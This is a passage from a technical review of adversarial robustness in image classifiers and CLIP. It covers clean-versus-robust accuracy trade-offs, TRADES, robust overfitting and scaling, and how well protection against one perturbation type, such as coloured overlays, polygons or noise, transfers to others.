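Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the class barely better than chance, but the average of all of them has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class about 99.9% of the time. To get high clean accuracy, a classifier should use the weak features and largely ignore the strong one.

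An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can use the weak features to fool the classifier. The shift moves their mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes them look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature, which is either +1 or −1, hardly changes.

This limits every possible classifier, not just the simple average. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy, for example, is wrong in only 1% of cases. The strong feature is wrong in 5%, so the classifier must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of the cases where they contradict the strong one. Under attack, the weak features contradict the strong one in the 95% of cases where the strong one is right. The classifier follows the weak features in at least four-fifths of those cases too, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

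A classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp / (1 − p). A clean accuracy of 96% allows a robust accuracy of up to 76%, while a classifier that uses only the strong feature has a clean and robust accuracy of 95%. The limit follows from the task, so more training data doesn't raise it.

Tsipras and colleagues also found that the effect on real images depends on the amount of training data. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, apparently because it acted like ordinary data augmentation. The benefit shrank as the number of images grew, and clean accuracy fell on the full datasets.

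Zhang and colleagues give a different example, in which inputs lie on a line and the two classes alternate in stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier exists, but an attacker who can shift inputs by up to ε can move any input into a neighbouring stripe.

Real photographs don't seem to be arranged like this. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that images of different classes in standard datasets lie much further apart than the usual budgets, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist. It attributes the trade-off seen in practice to current training methods. This is a good reason to doubt that the trade-off is inevitable for photographs, but it doesn't show how to train such a classifier on a limited number of images. Until someone finds a way, developers have to choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness.

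#### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues turn that choice into a setting. They divide a model's errors under attack into two groups: images that it misclassifies even without a perturbation, and images that it classifies correctly but that an allowed perturbation could push across the boundary to another class. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

min over f of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

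Here f is the model, and x′ can be any image within the budget around x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image x. The second measures how far the prediction on x′ can differ from the prediction on x. A larger 1/λ gives more weight to robustness.

On CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it further to 5 increased robust accuracy only to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy to 81.7%. The first increase therefore gained about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, while the second gained about one. On MNIST, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the task being easier.

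The table compares TRADES on a larger network with earlier and later results. The first three rows use a 20-step PGD attack. The last two come from the RobustBench leaderboard and use AutoAttack, which *RobustBench* describes as a combination of several white-box and black-box attacks. All perturbation budgets are about 8/255.

| Training | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
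| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 87.3 | 47.0 |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | CIFAR-10 | 88.6 | 49.1 |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 56.6 |
| Top leaderboard entry | CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| Top leaderboard entry | CIFAR-100 | 75.2 | 42.7 |

An ordinary network of the type used for TRADES gets 95.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images right. The best robust model is now within two points of that, but it is much larger. Robust accuracy remains 20 points below clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and more than 30 below on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

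#### The clean accuracy cost for overlays

The conflict between robustness and accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues describe probably matters less for overlays. Their attacker makes thousands of weak features point to the wrong class at once. An overlay can fade the details beneath its shapes and add new edges, but it can't change fine texture pixel by pixel to resemble another class. A model can therefore keep using fine texture in clean images and between the shapes. SwinV2-L, a strong classifier, also resists circles without special training.

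The measured losses in clean accuracy are also small. Fine-tuning ResNet50 on overlays lowered it by 3 to 5 points, and some of that drop may come from the additional training rather than the overlays. Rao and colleagues found no change in clean accuracy after training on patches.

TRADES would also work with overlays in place of small perturbations. Its second term needs no labels, so developers could train on unlabelled photographs. The limit on opacity would still matter, because if an overlay hides the object completely, the second term trains the model to repeat its original answer without any evidence for it.

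### Training data and model size

Robust classifiers can need more training images than ordinary ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) prove this for a simple task.

Suppose an input has 10,000 features, each equal to the class (+1 or −1) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A simple classifier multiplies each training example by its class, averages the results and uses the averages as weights. One training example is enough to give it a clean accuracy above 99.9%, because the noise in 10,000 features mostly cancels out.

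An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.5 reduces that accuracy to almost zero. The weights contain the noise of the single training example, and the attacker exploits it by shifting every feature against the sign of its weight. Training on more examples averages the noise away. Accuracy under attack is a little over half with five examples and exceeds 99% with ten. Schmidt and colleagues show that for tasks of this kind, whatever the training method, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, even where a single example is enough for clean accuracy.

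An attacker limited to something like an overlay would gain much less. If all 10,000 features must shift by 0.5 in the same direction, the errors in the weights largely cancel, and the classifier trained on one example still gets about 97% right. Real images and networks are more complicated, so the example only suggests that overlay training needs less additional data than training on small perturbations. The ResNet50 experiment is consistent with this, since it used no images beyond the ImageNet training set. However, nobody has measured how the protection changes with the number of images.

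#### Robust overfitting

Training for too long can also reduce robustness. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines, even as the model keeps improving on perturbed training images. They observed this decline, called robust overfitting, on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Stopping at the peak improved robustness about as much as nearly every earlier refinement of PGD training.

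Catastrophic overfitting is sudden and comes from a weak training attack, while robust overfitting is gradual and occurs even with a strong attack, because the model fits the particular training images too closely.

This could also happen with overlays. Zimmerli and colleagues trained for only three passes through ImageNet and don't report how accuracy under overlays changed along the way. A longer run would need a separate set of overlaid images for deciding when to stop.

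#### How far scaling helps

More data and larger models have produced much of the recent progress in robustness to small perturbations. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the dataset's own 50,000. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024), which measures how robust accuracy depends on model size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images.

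Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%, and that reaching that level by scaling alone would take an impractical amount of computation. From a small test, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some perturbations within the allowed limit change the small images so much that the original label no longer fits. Part of the remaining gap to 100% may therefore be impossible to close.

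A later leaderboard entry adds a filtering step called MeanSparse to the same model. Its robust accuracy appeared to rise to 75.3% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the new step reduced it to 73.1%, slightly below the original model's 73.7%.

No comparable scaling study exists for overlay training. Without such training, larger DINOv2 models resist overlays better than smaller ones, but this doesn't show how much the training would help them or how much it would reduce their accuracy on clean images.

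### The wider abilities of pretrained models

A model such as CLIP can lose an ability that a classifier with a fixed list of classes doesn't have. Fine-tuning it on one dataset can reduce its zero-shot accuracy, meaning its accuracy on categories it had no labelled training examples for, even while its accuracy on that dataset improves.

TeCoA, a method that Mao and colleagues published in 2023, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder with PGD on ImageNet. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and TeCoA trains it to match perturbed images with the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Nothing in this objective protects other categories. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, propose an alternative called FARE, which needs no labels:

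loss = max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

Here φ is the encoder in training, φ₀ is the original encoder, and z is any perturbed version of the image x. The loss is small only if φ gives every perturbed image nearly the same embedding as φ₀ gives the clean one. The table shows the accuracy of a large CLIP model, in percent. The last two columns are averages over 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

| Model | Budget in training | ImageNet, clean | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, attacked at 2/255 |
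|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 74.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2 | 60.0 | 43.6 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2 | 67.0 | 43.1 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2 | 54.2 | 42.3 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4 | 61.1 | 45.9 |

At the smaller budget, TeCoA raises clean accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet but lowers it by an average of 13 points on the other datasets, a loss that a test on ImageNet alone would miss. FARE loses only 6 points on those datasets, with almost the same robustness. Losses are much larger on unusual images. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite pictures, accuracy falls from 62.6% to about 26% with either method.

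Adversarial training takes little computation compared with CLIP's original training. Schlarmann and colleagues report that two epochs on ImageNet with ten PGD steps took about 0.2% as much. This matches a count of passes through the model. Two epochs of 1.28 million images, at 11 passes per image, come to about 28 million passes, while CLIP's original training processed 400 million images 32 times, or 12.8 billion.

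Newer methods further reduce the loss of clean accuracy, at least for very small perturbations. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues attack broad categories such as "canine" during training as well as specific ones such as "wolf". On a smaller CLIP model with a perturbation limit of 1/255, their method lowered average clean accuracy on 15 datasets from 64.9% to 62.1%, while TeCoA lowered it to 52.6% and FARE to 59.7%. Their method also raised accuracy under attack from 7.2% to 44.3%.

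Most of this advantage disappeared with stronger perturbations. At 4/255, the new method's clean accuracy was 38.8%, and TeCoA's was 37.7%. FARE's was only 0.3 points above TeCoA's in these tests, compared with 7 points in Schlarmann and colleagues' experiment with the larger model. A larger model evidently helps preserve clean accuracy. In Dong and colleagues' comparison at 1/255, moving TeCoA to a larger CLIP model raised clean accuracy from 52.6% to 66.4% but raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by less than a point.

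#### How much of the loss comes from fine-tuning itself

Some of the damage is not caused by perturbations. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) included a model fine-tuned only on clean images, a comparison missing from the ResNet50 experiment. They fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes, and tested the same type of CLIP model on the same 15 datasets as Dong and colleagues.

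| Fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, attacked at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 52.7 | 6.6 |
| TeCoA | 43.1 | 26.0 |
| FARE | 58.7 | 17.9 |
| SAFT-L | 55.3 | 35.4 |

SAFT-L, the researchers' own method, searches for perturbations that separate an image from several written descriptions of its class instead of one short phrase.

The original model scored 64.9% in Dong and colleagues' tests, so fine-tuning on clean images apparently lowered accuracy by about 12 points, and TeCoA's perturbations lowered it by another 10. This split is approximate because the two studies may have used slightly different test procedures. FARE also trains on perturbed images but scores 6 points higher than clean fine-tuning, probably because its loss keeps the encoder close to the original. The training objective can therefore affect clean accuracy more than perturbing the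 images does.

The choice of training images also matters. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues replaced Tiny-ImageNet with the full ImageNet, a second version of their method reached an average clean accuracy of 63.7% on the other datasets.

Adversarial training also lowers the performance of systems built on CLIP. LLaVA, which answers questions about images, uses CLIP's encoder. Replacing that encoder with the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 lowered LLaVA's average score on captioning and question answering from 76.2 to 71.1, and the corresponding TeCoA encoder lowered it to 61.6.

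### What to expect from overlay training

Fine-tuning a classifier with a fixed list of classes on random overlays should take about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and reduce clean accuracy by up to 5 points. The accuracy figure comes from a single model, and stronger overlays than those tested could increase the loss. Searching for harmful overlays would take roughly 2 to 11 times as much computation per update, and its effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

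For CLIP and similar models, the main risk is losing accuracy on categories outside the training set. No figures were reported for the CLIP model fine-tuned on hCaptcha-style overlays, so the size of this drop is also unknown. Results from clean fine-tuning suggest that it could be large even if the overlays themselves did no harm. A FARE-style loss, with overlaid images in place of faintly perturbed ones, is a sensible starting point because it penalises the encoder for departing from its original behaviour.

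An experiment with three copies of the same model could fill most of these gaps. Developers would fine-tune one on clean images, one on random overlays and one on the worst of several overlays, for the same number of updates. They could use the first copy to measure the loss from fine-tuning alone, then compare the copies to measure the added effects of the overlays and of searching for the worst one. Repeating the comparison with fewer training images would measure how much data the protection needs.

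## Why protection against one perturbation often fails against another

When Zimmerli and colleagues tested their fine-tuned ResNet50 models on overlays in unfamiliar colours, some of the protection disappeared. This can happen because adversarial training lowers the loss only on S, the chosen set of perturbations. A model can do well outside S only if what it learned on S also applies there.

### White and black overlays

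White and black overlays are a simple example of two sets of perturbations that hardly overlap. Under the blending formula, an overlay changes each pixel by αm(c − x). For white shapes (c = 1), the change is αm(1 − x), which is never negative, and for black shapes (c = 0), it is −αmx, which is never positive. The only change both colours can produce is zero. Training on white overlays alone therefore never darkens a pixel, and a low loss on those images does not guarantee a low loss on images with black overlays.

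Training on white overlays can even make a model less accurate on black ones. Suppose a classifier separates snowfields from forests by average brightness, and training puts the threshold halfway between the closest examples of the two classes. Shapes with an opacity of 0.5 cover half of each image. The table shows each image's resulting average brightness.

| Image | No overlay | White shapes | Black shapes |
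|---|---|---|---|
| Snowfield | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Forest | 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.225 |

Training on clean images puts the threshold at 0.55, which happens to separate all the snowfields from all the forests. Adding images with white overlays moves it to 0.6375, halfway between the brightness of a forest under white shapes (0.475) and that of a clean snowfield (0.8). A snowfield under black shapes has a brightness of only 0.6, so the classifier now labels it a forest. Training on both overlay colours gives a threshold of 0.5375 and no errors.

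Real networks use much more than brightness, and what they learn from white shapes may help with black ones. The formula also suggests that some new overlays are less risky than others. An image with grey shapes is a weighted average of the same image with white shapes and with black shapes:

x′(grey) = c · x′(white) + (1 − c) · x′(black)

A linear classifier scores the average of two images as the average of their scores. If it labels the white and black versions correctly, it therefore also labels every grey version correctly.

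Higher opacity offers no such protection. If a linear classifier scores the true class 3 points above the nearest competing class on a clean image and 2 points above it at opacity 0.25, the lead shrinks to 1 at opacity 0.5 and to 0 at 0.75. Deep networks aren't linear, so they may fail on a grey between two familiar colours or stay accurate at higher opacity than this calculation predicts.

### When one kind of robustness rules out another

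Training on both colours solved the problem with snowfields and forests. But for some tasks and attacks, no training can succeed. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for the toy task that Tsipras and colleagues used to study clean accuracy. As before, each input has one strong feature that matches the correct class 95% of the time and 10,000 weak features that are each only slightly correlated with it.

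The noise attacker from the earlier example can shift every feature by up to 0.06, which is enough to reverse the weak features but not the strong one. A sparse attacker can make changes whose absolute values add up to at most 2 (a budget in the ℓ1 norm). This attacker can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but the same budget is negligible when spread over 10,000 weak features.

| Classifier uses | No attack | Noise attacker | Sparse attacker |
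|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Average of weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Combining the features differently wouldn't help. After the noise attack, an input from class +1 has a strong feature that usually points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. An input from class −1 looks exactly the same after the sparse attack. A classifier that labels such inputs +1 is right after the noise attack and wrong after the sparse attack. The two accuracies add up to at most 100%, so their average is no better than guessing.

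Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for noise and small shifts of the image. They arrange the features in a grid and let the attacker move the strong feature to any of 49 positions, equivalent to shifts of up to three pixels in each direction. With at least 200 weak features and suitable settings, one classifier can keep its error below 10% under noise and another can under shifts, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks. A classifier that withstands shifts has to ignore the positions where the strong feature might be, which leaves it only the weak features, and noise can reverse those.

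These results depend on the attackers' budgets. If the sparse attacker's changes could total at most 0.5, the strong feature would keep its sign, and a classifier that used it alone would be right 95% of the time under both attacks. The proofs also assume that the features are independent within each class, which isn't true of pixels in a photograph. Tramèr and Boneh warn that such distributions are much simpler than real data and don't necessarily mean that adversarial examples are inevitable.

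The argument is even less likely to apply to overlays that leave the object recognisable to people. It requires attacked images from different classes to look the same, but a church under white circles doesn't look like a golf ball under black ones. A model could also recognise the type of overlay and respond accordingly. When a model trained on white shapes fails on black ones, it is probably because its training included no black shapes, not because a model can't be robust to both.

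### A bound on the loss under an unseen attack

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, derive a limit on how much worse a model can do when the attacker can use more perturbations than the defender trained against. They write S for the set of perturbations used in training and T for the attacker's larger set, which includes S. They split the model into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier g, which turns those numbers into class scores.

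The bound depends on how far perturbations can move the features, which Dai and colleagues call the variation:

V(h, T) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ ∈ T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Here T(x) is the set of all perturbed versions of the image x, including x itself. If L_S and L_T are the average worst-case losses over the two sets, then:

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

The constant σ limits how quickly g's output can change with the features, and ρ limits how quickly the loss can change with that output. An attacker who moves the features by a distance v changes the class scores by at most σv, and therefore raises the loss by at most ρσv. With ρ = 1, σ = 2 and a variation of 0.3, a loss of 0.4 under familiar attacks can rise to at most 1.0 under the new ones. With a variation of 5, the limit is 10.4, which is too high to be useful. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and may predict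 the actual loss poorly.

A defender who doesn't know T can't calculate the variation over it. The defender can measure the variation over S, but this helps only if low variation over S implies low variation over T. Dai and colleagues use the term "expansion function" for a function that bounds the variation over T given the variation over S. They prove that one exists for linear features and ℓp-bounded perturbations under a mild condition, but it is unclear whether one exists for neural networks.

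A feature that never changes under white overlays can still change under black ones. Suppose every photograph in a collection has an average brightness of at least 0.7. A network can easily compute a feature equal to the average brightness, capped at 0.7. White overlays can't lower the brightness, so the feature stays at 0.7. Black overlays can lower the brightness below 0.7, which lowers the feature too.

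#### Variation regularisation

The bound suggests a way to train. Dai and colleagues add a penalty for variation over S to the adversarial loss:

min over f of E [ max over x′ ∈ S(x) of L(f(x′), y) + λ · max over x′, x″ ∈ S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

For the second term, PGD searches for two perturbed versions of the same image whose features differ as much as possible. A larger λ gives this penalty more weight. In the main experiments, the features are the network's final class scores.

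The table compares a small ResNet with and without the penalty. "All attacks" is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack: the training attack, larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, small warps, and colour changes.

| Dataset and training attack | Clean | Training attack | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.3 |
| with penalty | 85.2 | 67.4 | 11.8 |
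| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 82.8 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| with penalty | 72.9 | 48.8 | 12.6 |
| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 88.9 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| with penalty | 85.2 | 83.1 | 6.8 |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 80.6 | 49.6 | 25.7 |
| with penalty | 78.0 | 50.8 | 31.8 |

The penalty helped every time and had little effect on accuracy under the training attack, but accuracy under all attacks remained low. The largest gain was for the CIFAR-10 model trained on ℓ2 perturbations, whose accuracy against an attacker who could also use warps rose from 0.8% to 34.4%. The penalty also lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 10 points and required computation for a second search.

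Dai and colleagues also measured variation on 315 saved copies of CIFAR-10 networks for each training attack. For ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the variation over the larger set, which supports using the method for these perturbations. Nobody appears to have made the same measurement for overlays of different colours.

### What models learn from one kind of perturbation

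In experiments with small perturbations, robustness to one type transfers only partly, if at all, to others. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studied ImageNet models trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks. According to Tramèr and Boneh, the study found that models trained on one type were not robust to the others.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) trained ResNet-50 models on 100 ImageNet classes and scored each model's accuracy under an attack relative to that of models trained on the same attack. A score near 100 means that the model did about as well as those models. The last column averages the scores for six other attacks: ℓ1 perturbations, elastic warping, changes to the JPEG-compressed image, fog, snow and Gabor noise (striped patterns).

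| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 2400/255 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Moderate ℓ∞ training helped against attacks not used in training. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but made the model less robust to the other attacks. Someone who tested only on ℓ∞ perturbations would have concluded that robustness was still improving. Training on ℓ2 perturbations transferred better and improved the scores against every attack except fog.

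Spatial changes are a harder test of whether protection carries over. Tramèr and Boneh trained one CIFAR-10 model on ℓ∞ noise with a budget of 4/255 and another on rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. The noise-trained model got 71.0% of images right under noise but about 9% under the worst rotation and shift, where a model without adversarial training got 5.9%. The rotation-trained model got about 83% right under rotations and shifts but 0.0% under noise.

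#### A shortcut for handwritten digits

Tramèr and Boneh trained a model on MNIST digits with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. Its accuracy was 91.4% under that attack but only 11.3% under an ℓ2 attack, barely above the 8.5% of an ordinary model. They traced this narrow protection to the model's first layer, which had learned filters that stay inactive until a pixel exceeds 0.3. Most pixels in these images are background, with a value of 0, so the ℓ∞ noise couldn't activate the filters there. An ℓ2 attack can, because it can change a few pixels by more than 0.3. A white overlay of opacity 0.4 would also pass the threshold, because it raises every background pixel beneath it to 0.4.

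The same shortcut can mislead testers. Below the threshold, the filters give a gradient of zero, so PGD gets no information about which pixels to change. The model therefore looked robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks that use gradients but failed against attacks that use only its predictions. Trying overlays at random avoids this problem because it doesn't require gradients.

#### Two kinds of noise that look alike

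Networks can fail to generalise even between perturbations that people find similar. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed no better than chance on images with uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel. But a network trained and tested on uniform noise recognised objects better than people did.

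In the blending formula, salt-and-pepper noise is an overlay of black and white single-pixel shapes at opacity 1. A network could handle it by ignoring extreme pixels, but that wouldn't help when noise affects every pixel. The accuracy figures don't show whether the network did this, but they do show that it didn't learn to handle noise in general.

### Coloured polygons and other visible patterns

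A later revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, offers the best evidence on whether ordinary adversarial training protects against overlays. The attacks in its benchmark, ImageNet-UA, change visible features of an image, and eight of them form a core set for routine testing. Each attack has full access to the model and uses PGD to find more harmful settings from a random start.

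Three of the attacks in the researchers' collection resemble geometric overlays:

- Kaleidoscope lays randomly coloured polygons over the image, then adjusts the colour inside each polygon and the brightness of the pixels along its border.
- Polkadot places randomly coloured circles at random points and adjusts their sizes.
- Prison lays grey bars across the image and adjusts only the pixels inside them, which makes it closer to a patch attack.

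Only Kaleidoscope is a core attack, and Kaufmann and colleagues don't list separate scores for the other two. Kaleidoscope scatters polygons at random instead of using a regular grid, and it gives the attacker finer control over their borders. People can still recognise the pictures. In a multiple-choice test with four raters per image, the majority answer was right for 93.0% of Kaleidoscope images and 95.4% of clean ones.

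The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 models under the eight core attacks at medium strength. The first column of figures is for an ordinary model under random settings, before any search. It comes from a test on 1,000 images, so its clean accuracy differs slightly from that in the next column.

| Attack | Ordinary, random settings | Ordinary, after search | ℓ∞-trained, after search | ℓ2-trained, after search |
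|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Kaleidoscope (polygons) | 6.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Gabor (striped noise) | 47.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Wood (concentric rings) | 55.7 | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Glitch (bars with shifted colours) | 55.8 | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Elastic (smooth warping) | 62.8 | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Pixel (coarse blocks) | 74.1 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| JPEG (compressed image) | 74.3 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
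| Snow (snowflakes) | 74.8 | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 |

Adversarial training on small perturbations was almost useless against polygons but helped much more against rings, which are also a geometric pattern laid over the image. This may be because most of the damage from rings came from the attacker's search, while polygons did severe damage without one. Randomly chosen rings left the ordinary model with an accuracy of 55.7%, whereas random polygons reduced it to 6.3% (first column). Training on small perturbations may protect against the fine adjustments an attacker makes during a search, but not against the large, visible shapes themselves. The training also hardly helped against Gabor noise, which fits this explanation because random Gabor noise did more damage than any other random attack except polygons. The explanation remains a hypothesis because it rests on only eight attacks.

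Results without any search support this. Averaged over the attacks, accuracy under random settings was 55.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50, 40.6% for the ℓ∞-trained model and 43.2% for the ℓ2-trained one. Each model kept about three-quarters of its clean accuracy (73%, 74% and 77%), so adversarial training made little difference to how well the models withstood random visible patterns. The adversarially trained models were less accurate overall because the training had lowered their clean accuracy.

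Larger models trained on ℓ∞ perturbations did little better. A vision transformer and a ConvNeXt kept 57.1% and 58.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, but only 8.1% and 2.5% under Kaleidoscope. Random polygons alone lowered the accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained Swin transformer from 71.1% to 10.2%. This result partly fills a gap in the 2024 overlay benchmark, which had no published result for an adversarially trained model. Kaufmann and colleagues don't report the same test for an ordinary Swin of that size, so it is unclear whether the training had any effect.

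Some models without adversarial training did much better. The large DINOv2 model reached 46.2% accuracy under Kaleidoscope, the highest listed. But its accuracy under small ℓ∞ perturbations fell from 15.3% with PGD to zero with a stronger attack, so a stronger search for polygons might lower its Kaleidoscope score too.

Models that withstand random shapes can also fail against shapes found by a search. A small ConvNeXt-V2 was 60.7% accurate under random polygons but only 3.5% accurate under polygons found by searching against that model. Polygons found by searching against ResNet-50 left the ConvNeXt's accuracy at 60.0%, almost the same as random ones did. The search evidently exploited weaknesses specific to the model it targeted, so an attacker without access to the model or a close substitute would gain little from it.

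### Training on warps, pasted patches and mixed images

Training on changes other than small pixel perturbations can protect against several unseen attacks, but the protection is uneven. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) compares models trained on ℓ2 perturbations, ℓ∞ perturbations and small warps, which move pixels instead of changing their values. The table gives their accuracy under twelve attacks, including the eight from ImageNet-UA.

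| Attack in the test | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training | Warp training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | 85.5 | 87.1 |
| ℓ2 | 70.0 | 59.4 | 5.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 29.4 | 51.0 | 0.1 |
| Warp | 0.8 | 6.3 | 56.2 |
| Recolouring | 33.7 | 56.3 | 5.7 |
| Gabor | 66.9 | 68.9 | 17.6 |
| Snow | 24.6 | 36.8 | 57.8 |
| Pixel | 15.0 | 20.6 | 5.9 |
| JPEG | 64.2 | 54.0 | 11.1 |
| Elastic | 45.1 | 51.0 | 76.0 |
| Wood | 70.9 | 64.2 | 77.5 |
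| Glitch | 80.3 | 75.9 | 54.0 |
| Kaleidoscope | 30.1 | 39.4 | 43.4 |

Warp training gave the best results on snow, rings and polygons, none of which warp the image. It also did best on elastic distortion, but that attack is adapted from the warp used in training. The same model classified at most about 11% of images correctly under ℓ2, ℓ∞, recolouring, pixelation and JPEG attacks. The table compares only adversarially trained models, so it doesn't show how much each method improved on ordinary training.

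The Kaleidoscope scores are far higher than those of the ResNet-50s in ImageNet-UA. These models also had much higher clean accuracy, so their task was probably easier, and the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Gabor noise shows the same difference, with the ℓ∞-trained model scoring 68.9% here and the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 scoring 1.2% in ImageNet-UA. Predicting transfer therefore requires knowing the dataset and the strength of the attack as well as its name.

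The 2025 study also added a regularisation penalty. At the highest strength tested, it raised average accuracy across the twelve attacks from 44.3% to 49.2% for ℓ2 training and from 48.7% to 51.6% for ℓ∞ training. It hardly helped against Kaleidoscope, the polygon attack, where accuracy rose from 30.1% to 31.4% with one type of training and fell from 39.4% to 38.4% with the other.

Training with partly covered images has similar limits. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training photograph over part of another, without searching for harmful positions. In tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 4.4% to 17.9% under elastic warping, from 6.3% to 15.5% under rings and from 0.3% to 6.7% under pixelation. Clean accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.6%. Accuracy under Kaleidoscope was still only 0.1%, so training on partly hidden objects evidently didn't prepare the model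 for many coloured shapes at once.

AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of each training image, also improved robustness without training on adversarial examples. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, AugMix raised ResNet-50's average score on the six unseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2. The scores for snow and Gabor noise more than doubled, but the JPEG score stayed at 1.8.

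### What kind of similarity predicts transfer

The size of a new perturbation predicts poorly whether a model can handle it, because white and black shapes can change a mid-grey pixel by the same amount but in opposite directions. Human judgement isn't reliable either, as the two kinds of noise show.

Mintun (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, represents each image change as a point in a feature space and calculates a "Minimal Sample Distance" between the changes used in training and those in the test. Smaller distances correlated strongly with fewer errors. Recent augmentation methods were much less effective against new corruptions chosen to be far from those in the standard ImageNet-C benchmark. Their good results on the benchmark had apparently depended partly on its resemblance to their training images.

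This evidence comes from random corruptions, so the measure may not predict accuracy when an attacker searches for the worst case. It is more relevant to overlays with random or fixed settings, although nobody appears to have calculated these distances for them.

A distance based only on pixels would be misleading. Take a uniform mid-grey image in which white shapes with an opacity of 0.3 cover a quarter of the area, and change the overlay in one of two ways:

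- Move the shapes into the gaps. The old and new images then differ by 0.15 over half of their pixels, an average of 0.075.
- Leave the shapes where they are and make them black. The images then differ by 0.30 over a quarter of their pixels, which is also an average of 0.075.

Moving an overlay's shapes can produce the same pixel distance as turning them black. But a convolutional network such as ResNet50 applies the same filters across the whole image, so it should respond similarly to the moved shapes. Black shapes reverse the contrast at every edge, so filters that respond to a bright shape on a darker background may not respond to them at all. A useful measure would have to compare overlays by their effect on a network's features. It could be tested on the ResNet50 models, whose protection carried over better to new shapes than to new colours.

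## Ways to cover more kinds of perturbation

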